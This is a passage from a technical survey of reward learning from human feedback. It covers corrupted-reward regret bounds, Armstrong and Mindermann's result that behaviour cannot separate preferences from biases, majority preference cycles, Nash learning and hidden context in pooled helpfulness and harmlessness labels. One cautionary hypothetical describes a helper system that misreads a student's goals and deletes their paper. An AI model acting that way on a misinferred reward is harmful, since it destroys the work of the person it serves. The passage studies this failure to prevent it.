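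Their proof pairs each possible world with its mirror image. If the true reward in some situation is r, the mirror world has a true reward of 1 − r and a corruption that produces exactly the same signal. The robot sees the same signals in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Suppose it earns a total of G over t steps in the first world. It then earns t − G in the mirror world. If the highest possible total in the first world is M and the lowest is m, the highest in the mirror world is t − m. The regrets in the two worlds add up to

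$$(M - G) + \big((t - m) - (t - G)\big) = M - m.$$

The regret in at least one of the worlds is therefore half of M − m or more. For the world with the largest M − m, that difference is the largest regret any behaviour could cause. So whatever the robot does, its worst-case regret is at least half the maximum.

Suppose a system comments on 100 essays and earns 1 for each comment of the kind the annotator wants. If it is candid about c essays and flattering about the rest, it loses 100 − c when the annotator wants candour and c when the annotator wants flattery. Whatever c is, the larger of these two losses is at least 50. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example in which only one of two states earns reward, and it could be either. The best policy for the worst case is to alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value.

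Armstrong and Mindermann observed that an unknown planner hides the reward function just as arbitrary corruption does, so the same bound applies. A referee, whose comments appear on NeurIPS's page for their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), thought this part added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem and that the main contribution was the result about simplicity. The bound covers only the worst case, so an ordinary learner won't necessarily lose half the reward it could have earned.

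Everitt and colleagues got positive results by limiting the corruption. They assumed that designers could guarantee the signal was correct in some situations, and that it was wrong in at most q of the others. The number q is an error allowance, counted in situations instead of labels. Unlike Hirsh, they didn't assume that the errors were small, because the shower gives the robot its highest signal for something worthless.

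### Perfect explanations that miss the point

Learners usually get around results like Theorem 1 by preferring simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. To test whether this works here, Armstrong and Mindermann built three "degenerate" explanations, which fit the policy perfectly but give the learner no useful information about what the person wants. The first three rows of the table show these explanations applied to the annotator. The last two rows show the explanation that the annotator wants candour but is sometimes swayed by flattery, and then its reverse.

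| Planner | Reward on facts (candid, flattering) | Reward on essays (candid, flattering) | What a system maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: always outputs the observed policy | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Copy the annotator |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Do the opposite of the annotator |
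| Swayed: seeks reward, except on essays | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Always be candid |
| Reverse of swayed: avoids reward, except on essays | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Always flatter |

With the indifferent planner, the annotator wants nothing and follows a rule. With the greedy planner, they want to do exactly what they do, so every choice is perfect by definition. With the anti-greedy planner, they always pick the response they hate more. All five rows predict the same two choices.

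### Why the razor doesn't remove them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs a higher starting probability. In the usual version, each extra bit halves the probability.

Their Proposition 7 is that the degenerate explanations are among the simplest that fit. Some planner and reward function together form the simplest explanation of the policy. Running that planner on that reward function produces the policy, so adding one short instruction to the pair's program gives a program for the policy. A second short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate explanation. For the greedy planner, that instruction is "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else". Each degenerate explanation is therefore at most a few instructions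 longer than the simplest one.

The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express these instructions briefly. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol and every other explanation is extremely long. No agreed definition excludes such languages, so Armstrong and Mindermann state the result in terms of a constant c, the most that any of these conversions adds to an explanation's length.

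The size of the constant c matters because an explanation 20 bits longer than another has about a millionth of its probability under the usual prior. A degenerate explanation could therefore be among the simplest and still be very improbable, if another is 20 bits shorter. The NeurIPS referee made a related complaint about an earlier draft, that a huge number of explanations count as among the simplest if the constant is large.

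By Proposition 8, if a planner and a reward function explain the policy, so does the reversed planner with the negated reward function, because the two changes cancel out. Reversing both takes only a short instruction, so the two explanations have similar complexity. Which one is shorter may depend on something as trivial as whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding the highest value or the lowest. More observations can't distinguish them, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

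Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann considered adding a program's running time to its length. This doesn't penalise the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy. The other two degenerate explanations also stay simple, provided the planner can read the reward function's source code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't work either, because in each degenerate explanation one of the two is trivial. Requiring them to be equally complex would exclude all three, but a learner could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

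### The disputed step

The two propositions don't show that a simplicity prior would choose a degenerate explanation over the sensible one. That would require the sensible explanation to be clearly more complex than the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but they can't prove it, because "sensible" means compatible with human judgements of rationality, and nobody has formally defined those judgements.

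Their first argument is that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, a bias known as anchoring. A sensible explanation of people's behaviour would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, so the explanation must contain choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. American and Indian participants explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and some people, after hearing an argument, changed their minds about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. The third is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating wants from errors.

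Critics can accept all of this and still reject the conjecture, because the sensible explanation can be very complex and still be the simplest one available. The shortest program that reproduces human behaviour may work roughly as people imagine the brain does, with wants and a flawed process for pursuing them. Every degenerate explanation must contain the policy in some form. If the shortest way to write the policy is to write the sensible planner and reward function and apply the planner to the reward function, then each degenerate explanation contains the sensible one plus extra instructions. Propositions 7 and 8 would still hold, but the razor would favour the sensible explanation.

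The critics can also point to physics, which explains events by laws and starting conditions. One could instead propose that the universe started empty and has a single law listing everything that will ever happen. Or the starting conditions could contain the full list and the laws could do nothing. By the reasoning behind Proposition 7, both theories are only slightly longer than the simplest one. Most people still think simplicity is a good guide in physics.

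The main reply to the critics is that biases contain information. Someone who knew the annotator's true planner and reward function could calculate how far each choice falls short of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this calculation is trivial for the degenerate explanations, because the shortfall is always zero for the indifferent and greedy planners and always the same amount for the anti-greedy one. A program for the sensible explanation therefore has to contain enough information to produce both the behaviour and a detailed description of the person's errors. It must be longer than the degenerate programs unless there is a simple way to derive the errors from the behaviour, and nobody has found one.

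The critics can answer that this assumes what it should prove. If the shortest program for the behaviour already computes it from wants and errors, the program contains the map, and including the map adds no length. The open question is therefore whether the shortest program for human behaviour contains the sensible explanation. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so neither side can settle this by calculation. The NeurIPS referee expected the central claim to hold but asked for more rigorous support.

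The shortest program might also contain nothing that looks like a reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values instead of starting with them. If so, a learner that found the shortest program would still have to decide which parts of it count as what the person wants.

Even if the critics are right, Proposition 8 remains a problem, since the reverse of the sensible explanation is nearly as simple. Reversals in physics are harmless because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable for a physicist. But two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can require opposite actions, so the choice between them matters for a system that will act on one.

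### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for these beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They compare the problem to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

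The Bradley-Terry model includes the normative assumption that annotators choose the better response more often than the worse one. This excludes the reversed explanations in the table. But the model also treats a consistent choice as evidence of a preference, so it would represent the annotator as wanting flattery about essays, even if the annotator chose it out of bias.

A person's reasoning may also be evidence of what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens would beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have guessed from his confidence that he has the tens. In this hand, these two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.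 If someone could see Alice's reasoning, they could check whether she used the cards or Bob's manner. But they would first need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

It is unclear how many such assumptions a learner needs. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, developers label a few examples, such as marking a particular case of anchoring as a bias, and add general statements such as "people are at least weakly rational". The learner can then start to make sense of psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, which contain far more information about what people want. Without these labels and statements, the theorem applies to texts as well. One of the simplest explanations of a psychology paper is then that a perfectly rational person wrote it for their own reasons,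 whether or not its content is true, as a dishonest politician might give a speech.

In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled to separate with a few examples. Armstrong thinks anchoring has almost the same form as a taste, and notes that moral preferences about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. A learner might then sort the labelled examples correctly but get everything else wrong. A more intelligent learner would have the same problem, because its categories would still differ from the ones people have in mind.

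In a talk the same year, Armstrong guessed that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest and the remaining 98% easy. He also warned that programmers add normative assumptions without noticing. If a clickbait filter removes an article the programmer thinks is fine, the programmer fixes the "bug" and so adds their own values to the system. This often works because people's values are similar, but nothing in the data showed that the filter was wrong.

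In the comments on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For instance, people often give less weight to the future when they choose than when they say what they would prefer. If a person's wants are the same in both cases but their biases differ, a mismatch between the two is evidence of bias. This approach would need fewer assumptions, but the learner would still have to assume that approval is closer to what the person wants.

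### Learning the biases along with the goal

Several researchers had built learners that correct for one known bias, such as a weakness for immediate rewards. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) instead tested using a neural network as the planner, so that it could learn whatever biases a person had.

They illustrate the need for this with a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. If a learner assumes the student has a weakness for immediate rewards, it might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A system trying to help might then delete the paper so the student could enjoy writing it again.

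The demonstrators in the experiments were programs that moved around a 14-by-14 grid, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others were overconfident, underconfident, short-sighted or prone to stop at a small reward on the way to a larger one. Each type also had a version that chose its moves with some randomness, which made 12 demonstrators. The learner saw 8,000 demonstrations from one demonstrator and had to infer the rewards. Shah and colleagues then calculated what percentage of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

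They first assumed only that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar grids. This still leaves reversed explanations possible, so they tried two additions. In one, they trained the network to plan perfectly before giving it any demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrator is close to perfect. In the other, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of the grids, so that it could learn the biases there and then infer the rewards on the remaining 1,000. They compared both with learners that assumed a fixed planner.

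| What the learner assumed about the planner | Average of all 12 | Perfect demonstrator | Overconfident | Perfect but with random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same on all grids | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Same on all grids and close to perfect | 86.4 | 88.5 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
| Same on all grids, with most rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 82.1 | 91.4 |
| Perfect | 67.0 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 8.5 |
| Better moves more likely | 79.7 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 90.7 |
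| Perfect, with exact calculation instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 8.7 |

The first row illustrates the theorem. When the learner assumed nothing about how good the demonstrator was, the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Yet it predicted behaviour better than the other learners did. On new grids it predicted 72% of the perfect demonstrator's moves, compared with 62% for the learner that knew most of the rewards. Developers who judged the learners by their predictions would have picked the one with the worst goal.

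On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming a fixed planner, but the network's imprecise planning reduced performance more than the biases did. When the demonstrator had a bias but made no random moves, an exact calculation that wrongly assumed perfect planning scored between 87% and 99%, more than either method of learning the bias. It did badly when the moves were random, falling to 8.7% for the demonstrator in the last column. Shah and colleagues, who did not test real people, concluded that learners would need some knowledge of human biases as well as flexibility for the foreseeable future.

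In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. He also admitted that he couldn't define what it means for someone to plan "in the same way" on different grids, because a long list of unrelated behaviours is technically a single planner. In practice, the experiment relied partly on neural networks' inductive bias towards simple functions. Filan suggested getting known rewards from real people by paying them in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected utility. By then Shah was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and then perfectly optimising it would not work, and he preferred systems that check with people as they go.

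A known bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole no matter which of the rewards beyond it is larger, so their choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The learner benefits only if it knows that the person is optimistic.

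### Declared limits and interventions

More recent work assumes less. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) doesn't assume a particular kind of error. It accepts any reward function under which each demonstrator's loss stays within a declared limit, as Lazzati and Metelli did for an imperfect expert. If the demonstrators come close enough to ideal behaviour, or together cover enough of the possible behaviour, the learner can recover the same set of reward functions it would have inferred from an ideal demonstrator.

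In the annotator example, the limit determines which goals fit. Suppose there is one prompt of each kind and the right response to each earns 1. The annotator's choices lose 1 out of a possible 2 if they want candour throughout or flattery throughout, 0 if they want exactly what they chose, and 2 if they want the reverse. A limit of 0 therefore admits only the goal that matches their choices exactly. A limit of 1 also admits candour throughout and flattery throughout, and a limit of 2 admits all four goals. The right limit can't be inferred from the annotator's behaviour.

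Another approach is to change what the person experiences. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users with confirmation bias, who learn from experience but play down results that contradict what they already believe. Such a user has some chance of sticking with an inferior option forever, and an observer who only watches may never be able to separate the bias from the preference. The paper proves that a series of interventions with zero reward makes it possible to tell them apart. As with Shah and colleagues' known rewards, the observer doesn't have to guess what these outcomes were worth. The proof assumes a specific mathematical form for the bias, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Feedback is also ambiguous when an annotator sees only part of what a system did, even if they judge that part perfectly.

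### Whether language models already have the assumptions

Language models are trained on the kinds of text that Armstrong hoped a learner could use, such as psychology papers and novels. Pretraining might therefore have given them the assumptions people share about each other, and some values as well.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. It tests whether language models wrongly infer preferences from human behaviour and then apply them to their own choices. One study tested whether models judged a fixed payment more attractive in a currency that people prefer, although the two currencies exchanged one for one. A second study used behaviour that clearly doesn't indicate a preference. For example, people would rather have two US dollars than one yen because the dollars are worth more. The models misread this kind of behaviour too. The paper suggests that studies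 describing a human bias may even make models more likely to show it.

This resembles Armstrong's pessimistic case, in which a learner reads a paper about a bias and copies the behaviour without learning that it is a mistake. But the experiments measured only the models' own choices. A model could copy a bias in its own choices and still recognise it in an annotator, and a reward learner would need only to recognise it.

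## Majority preferences that form a cycle

Even a learner with an exact model of how each annotator's choices relate to what that annotator wants could fail to find a reward function for the group. The majority's choices can contradict one another even when each person has a consistent ranking and every label is correct.

The three annotators from the introduction, who rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, produce such a cycle. If all three judge every pair, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A, so no reward function can reproduce the majority votes. If a third of a large population holds each ranking, even unlimited labels would not remove the cycle, because two thirds of the population hold each majority preference.

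### When a reward function exists

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that a reward function give one response a higher reward than another whenever more than half of people prefer it. The function doesn't have to predict the size of the majority. They proved that, if no vote is tied, such a function exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

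If the majority preferences contain no cycle, some set of rewards agrees with every majority. A path that starts at any response and keeps moving to one that beats it can never return to an earlier response, so it must stop at a response that nothing beats. That response gets the highest reward, and repeating the process with the remaining responses gives the next highest, until every response has a reward.

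Longer cycles always contain a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Checking every set of three responses is therefore enough to find out whether a reward function exists.

The theorem applies to the Bradley-Terry model and to any other formula for turning rewards into choices, as long as the formula predicts that most people will prefer the response with the higher reward.

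### How likely cycles are among many responses

Liu and colleagues simulated random mixes of people holding the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% of the mixes produce a cycle. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the exact figure as 1/16, assuming every mix is equally likely.

The probability rises quickly with the number of responses. Liu and colleagues first assumed that each annotator's ranking is drawn at random, with all rankings equally likely, an assumption called impartial culture. With at least three annotators and n responses, they proved that the probability of at least one cycle is at least

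$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants.

A calculation for three annotators shows where the exponential comes from. Their rankings of three responses can combine in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, a chance of 1 in 18. A longer list can be divided into separate groups of three, each with an independent 1 in 18 chance, so a list of 30 responses contains a cycle at least 44% of the time, and a list of 300 at least 99.7% of the time.

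Liu and colleagues extended the result to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks each later choice from the remaining responses in the same way. The probability of a cycle still approaches one exponentially, as long as all the weights stay between two fixed limits.

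That condition matters a lot because it means no response can be more than a fixed number of times as attractive as another, however many responses there are. A language model can produce endless responses that nearly everyone would rank below a good one, and adding them needn't create cycles that include the good one. This model of annotators also assumes they draw their rankings independently from one distribution, which leaves out groups with different values.

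Impartial culture is also a pessimistic assumption. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) cites a paper titled "The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles". According to *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018), cycles under this assumption are most likely when every pairwise vote is almost tied. Many of the cycles the theorem predicts could therefore rest on majorities barely above one half.

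A cycle among poor responses may also have no effect on a system that gives only one answer. It matters more whether there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats each of the others in a majority vote. One can exist even when the responses below it form a cycle. Liu and colleagues proved that, under the same assumptions, the probability of a Condorcet winner also falls towards zero as the number of responses $n$ grows, but slowly. With three annotators, it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner only about ten times less likely.

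### A Nash equilibrium instead of a reward

Liu and colleagues analyse an alternative that doesn't use a reward function. In Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, a network estimates the chance that people prefer one response to another. Two copies of a language model then play a game that a copy wins by producing the response people would prefer. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither copy can improve its chances of winning by changing only its own behaviour.

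In the three-person example, no single response is an equilibrium. If one copy always answers A, the other can answer C and win two thirds of the time. The equilibrium is to give A, B and C with probability one third each. Against this mixture, an opponent that always answers A ties with A, beats B two thirds of the time and beats C one third of the time, which averages to one half. The same holds for B and C, so no opponent can average more than one half.

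When the majorities differ in size, the mixture changes in a less obvious way. Suppose four of ten annotators rank the responses ABC, two rank them BCA and four rank them CAB. Then 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The table compares the equilibrium with a Bradley-Terry fit in which annotators compare every pair equally often.

| Response | Annotators who rank it first | Bradley-Terry reward | Share in the Nash equilibrium |
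|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 10 | 0.27 | 20% |
| B | 2 of 10 | −0.27 | 20% |
| C | 4 of 10 | 0 | 60% |

A system that fully maximises the Bradley-Terry reward always answers A, although six of the ten annotators prefer C to A. A comes first because the fit ranks responses by their average share of wins, as the Borda count does, and A's large win over B raises its average. C gets the largest share in the equilibrium because it beats A, the only response that wins any comparison by a large margin.

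The mixture only partly preserves minority preferences, although Liu and colleagues present it as a way to do so. Four annotators rank A first and four rank C first, yet C appears three times as often. In one of the paper's own examples, four responses form a cycle and the equilibrium never produces one of them. If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium always gives that response, however small its majorities. In another of the paper's examples, one response beats the other three with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. It receives all the probability, even though nearly half the population prefers the other response in each comparison. The mixture therefore reflects a conflict between majorities rather than how many people want each response.

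Voting theorists call the equilibrium a maximal lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the spread of probability as a record of the unresolved disagreement. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that a Condorcet winner should always be chosen when one exists, because it best represents the population.

Training may also fail to reach the equilibrium. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses a method that repeatedly updates a language model on comparisons of its own responses. If the preferences form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, the model can keep moving from one favoured response to the next. Smaller updates and a stronger pull towards a fixed starting model make this less likely.

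### The cycle sum

Liu and colleagues' condition concerns only which response wins each vote. A stricter test is whether a reward function can reproduce the exact vote percentages under the Bradley-Terry model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) measures failure on this test with a cycle sum.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two rewards equals the log-odds of the vote, which is the natural logarithm of the share in favour divided by the share against. The cycle sum adds the log-odds around three responses:

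$$S = \ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} + \ln\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}} + \ln\frac{p_{CA}}{1-p_{CA}},$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the share of people who prefer A to B. If rewards produced these shares, the sum would be

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0,$$

because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the three-person example, every share is two thirds, every log-odds is ln 2, and the sum is 3 ln 2, or about 2.1. No choice of rewards can bring it to zero.

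Xing (2026) states in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that, if the comparisons link all the responses, exact rewards exist if and only if the log-odds around every cycle sum to zero. A majority cycle always gives a non-zero sum because all three terms have the same sign. The sum can also be non-zero even when the majorities agree on a clear ranking.

In one of Xing's examples, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. These majorities all agree with the ranking ABC, so a reward function exists in Liu and colleagues' sense. But the Bradley-Terry fit scores B above A, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The standard method can therefore miss a suitable reward function even when one exists.

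### Equal rewards can hide a conflict

The best Bradley-Terry fit to a symmetric cycle is three equal rewards, which imply an even split on every pair. When every majority is two thirds and annotators compare each pair equally often, the average penalty per label is 0.693 nats, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts the true percentages. The difference of 0.057 nats, or 0.082 bits, is the extra penalty from fitting a single reward function to the votes.

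Every annotator in the example has a firm ranking, and two thirds of them would object to any given choice, but anyone who saw only these rewards would conclude that the group doesn't care which response it gets. Xing proves that when votes are fairly close, the fit is approximately a projection that keeps the part of the log-odds that rewards can express and discards the cyclic part. When the whole pattern is cyclic, the rewards come out equal.

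Xing adds that votes can split near 50% either because two responses are about equally good or because one has a serious flaw that annotators rarely notice. Labels alone can't show which is the case.

With equal rewards, the final system's choice among A, B and C depends on the language model's tendencies before reinforcement learning. Small changes in data collection can also break the tie. If annotators compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, and every majority stays at two thirds, the best-fitting rewards become 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. A system that maximised this reward would always answer A. The developers' choice of which pairs to show would then have decided the system's goal, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

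### Features that hide or reveal the cycle

A reward model can give two responses different rewards only if its network represents them differently. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two yes-or-no features. Response A has only the first, B only the second, and C both. A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish A from C, so it gives them equal rewards and predicts an even split, although two thirds prefer C. If the model uses both features, it can distinguish all three responses, but no rewards can match all three majority preferences because they form a cycle.

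A reward model's excess penalty is its penalty beyond that of a model that uses the true percentages. Dong and colleagues split this excess into two parts. The embedding loss comes from differences between responses that the features can't represent. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the features can represent but no reward function can fit. If the features make every response look the same, the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is large, whereas if they distinguish every response, the whole excess is agreement cost. Dong and colleagues prove that the agreement cost is at least proportional to a weighted average of the squared cycle sums, so large cycles add much more to the penalty than small ones.

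In the two-feature example, coarser features hide the conflict but don't change the total excess. With only the first feature, A's win over B and C's loss to B average out to an even split, so no cycle is visible. The model predicts 50% for every pair, as it does with both features. The excess is 0.057 per comparison in both cases, but it counts as embedding loss with one feature and as agreement cost with both.

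Dong and colleagues tested the split on simulated annotators and three real datasets: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot answers (MT-Bench). They represented the real items with two pretrained text encoders and varied the number of dimensions. With more dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number, which they take as evidence that richer features can make a reward model worse.

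If richer features keep everything in the coarser ones, as the theory assumes, then any reward function available with the coarse features is also available with the rich ones. A perfectly fitted model would therefore do no worse with the rich features. Any increase in the total must come from something else, such as incomplete training or a limit on the size of the rewards. The experiments still show the conflict becoming more visible as features improve.

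The researchers also simulated ten rounds in which they alternately refitted the reward model and shifted the data towards high-scoring responses. The total excess penalty rose over the rounds, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the number of dimensions. Training features and rewards together therefore does not guarantee a good balance between the two kinds of loss.

### Cycle rates in real preference data

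Counting majority cycles requires several people to judge the same items. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compare images from four generators on nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each. They also drew samples of the same size from older datasets for comparison.

| Data, with five raters and four items | Sets with a majority cycle |
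|---|---|
| Random rankings | 21.1% |
| Film ratings (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
| Sushi rankings | 10.7% |
| Graphic designs, depending on the criterion | 6.2% to 15.0% |
| Photo-style AI images (HPSv2) | 6.0% |

No single designer's released choices form a cycle, so the cycles in the design data come from combining different designers' choices. Every cycle rate is below the rate expected from random choices, though for five of the nine design criteria the difference could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that designers vary individually around a weak common ranking and don't form factions.

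The cycle rate alone can't rule out factions. If three designers rank the images ABCD and two rank them DCBA, the larger faction wins every vote and no cycle appears. With only five raters, the rates also include cycles that arise by chance from who was on the panel. A larger panel from the same population might have fewer.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) treats sets of rankings from sports competitions, music charts and comparisons of cities as elections, and finds a Condorcet winner in 86% of them. Another 8% lack one only because of a tie. Among the city rankings, only 37% have a winner. Earlier studies found fewer elections without a winner, 6.7% in one dataset and under 0.3% in the others.

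Comparable rates for chatbot responses are scarce, because few datasets have many people judging the same prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents its dataset as the first with this kind of overlap, including 2,582 prompts that at least ten people annotated. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses sets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples, but the experimenters built them by switching criteria between comparisons, for instance from honesty to helpfulness, so the size of these sets can't be used to estimate how often cycles occur naturally.

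### Whether the conflict is large enough to matter

Critics can accept all the theorems and still argue that cycles are too rare or too weak to affect real systems. The best evidence for this comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 32 models and found that the cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it appeared. Sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). But using the best-fitting scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correction for noise. The loss for the symmetric two-thirds cycle is about 60 times the corrected figure.

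*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger dataset, 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 language models. The votes departed clearly from the Bradley-Terry model when the two language models compared were related. For example, Llama 3 70B beats the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, but their results against other models imply 60.3%. This gap makes the cycle sum non-zero but does not require a majority cycle. Correcting for such effects moved no model by more than 8 points on the Elo scale and barely changed the ranking. More flexible statistical models, including one designed to represent cycles, reduced the average penalty on new votes by at most 0.02%.

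The top of the ranking can also be clear when the rest isn't. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) analysed a selection of Arena models in which GPT-4 beat every other model, even though the votes as a whole didn't fit a single ordering.

So the objection largely holds for leaderboards. It is weaker for reward models, because Arena scores a language model across all its prompts, while a reward model scores individual responses to one prompt. Pooling prompts can cancel out conflicts that run in different directions on different prompts, and it can also create a cycle that exists on no single prompt. For this reason, Bakshi and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to reward models.

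A low average also reveals little about how the conflict is distributed across prompts. A reward model's loss of 0.0013 bits per comparison could come from a slight inconsistency on every prompt, which would hardly matter, or from a full two-thirds cycle on about 1.6% of prompts and none on the others. On the prompts with a cycle, the reward model would score the answers equally, and the system's answer would depend on its starting tendencies or on which pairs the developers happened to compare most.

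## One reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Combining labels can distort the learned goal even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effect of hidden context, which is anything that influences a label but isn't in the reward model's input. The input is normally just a prompt and a response, so hidden context includes the annotator's identity, what the annotator knew, and which instructions the annotator followed.

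The main example is Anthropic's HH dataset. For one part of it, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other they chose the less harmful one. Two annotators following these different instructions could disagree about the same pair and both be right, because a response with dangerous instructions can be more helpful than a refusal and also more harmful. Once developers pool the two parts, a single reward model has to fit both kinds of label.

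Siththaranjan and colleagues write the utility, or value, of a response a in a hidden context z as u(a, z). The context can be the labelling objective, the annotator's identity or a momentary error of judgement. Every label is correct in its context, but the learner observes only how often one response beats another across all contexts.

### How the fit combines two goals

Their Theorem 3.1 is that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the other options on average. If p(a, b) is the share of labels that prefer a to b, the best-fitting rewards satisfy

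$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

for every response a. The left side adds up the wins that the rewards predict for a, and the right side adds up its actual wins. Raising a's reward increases every term on the left, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces this equation to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

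The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a penalty on large rewards, which keeps the rewards finite without changing their order.

The Borda count is also an average of percentiles, where a response's percentile in each hidden context is the share of other responses it beats. Suppose an unsafe answer beats 90% of other responses on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness, while a refusal beats 20% on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. If the labels are split evenly between the two objectives, the unsafe answer averages 55% and the refusal 50%. The reward model therefore scores the unsafe answer higher, although no annotator was asked to weigh one objective against the other.

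### A mild preference outvotes a large need

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they prefer. Some responses describe the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else. The utilities below are invented.

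| Users | Share | Utility of grant information | Utility of essay advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Low-income | 20% | 10 | 1 |
| Average | | 2 | 1 |

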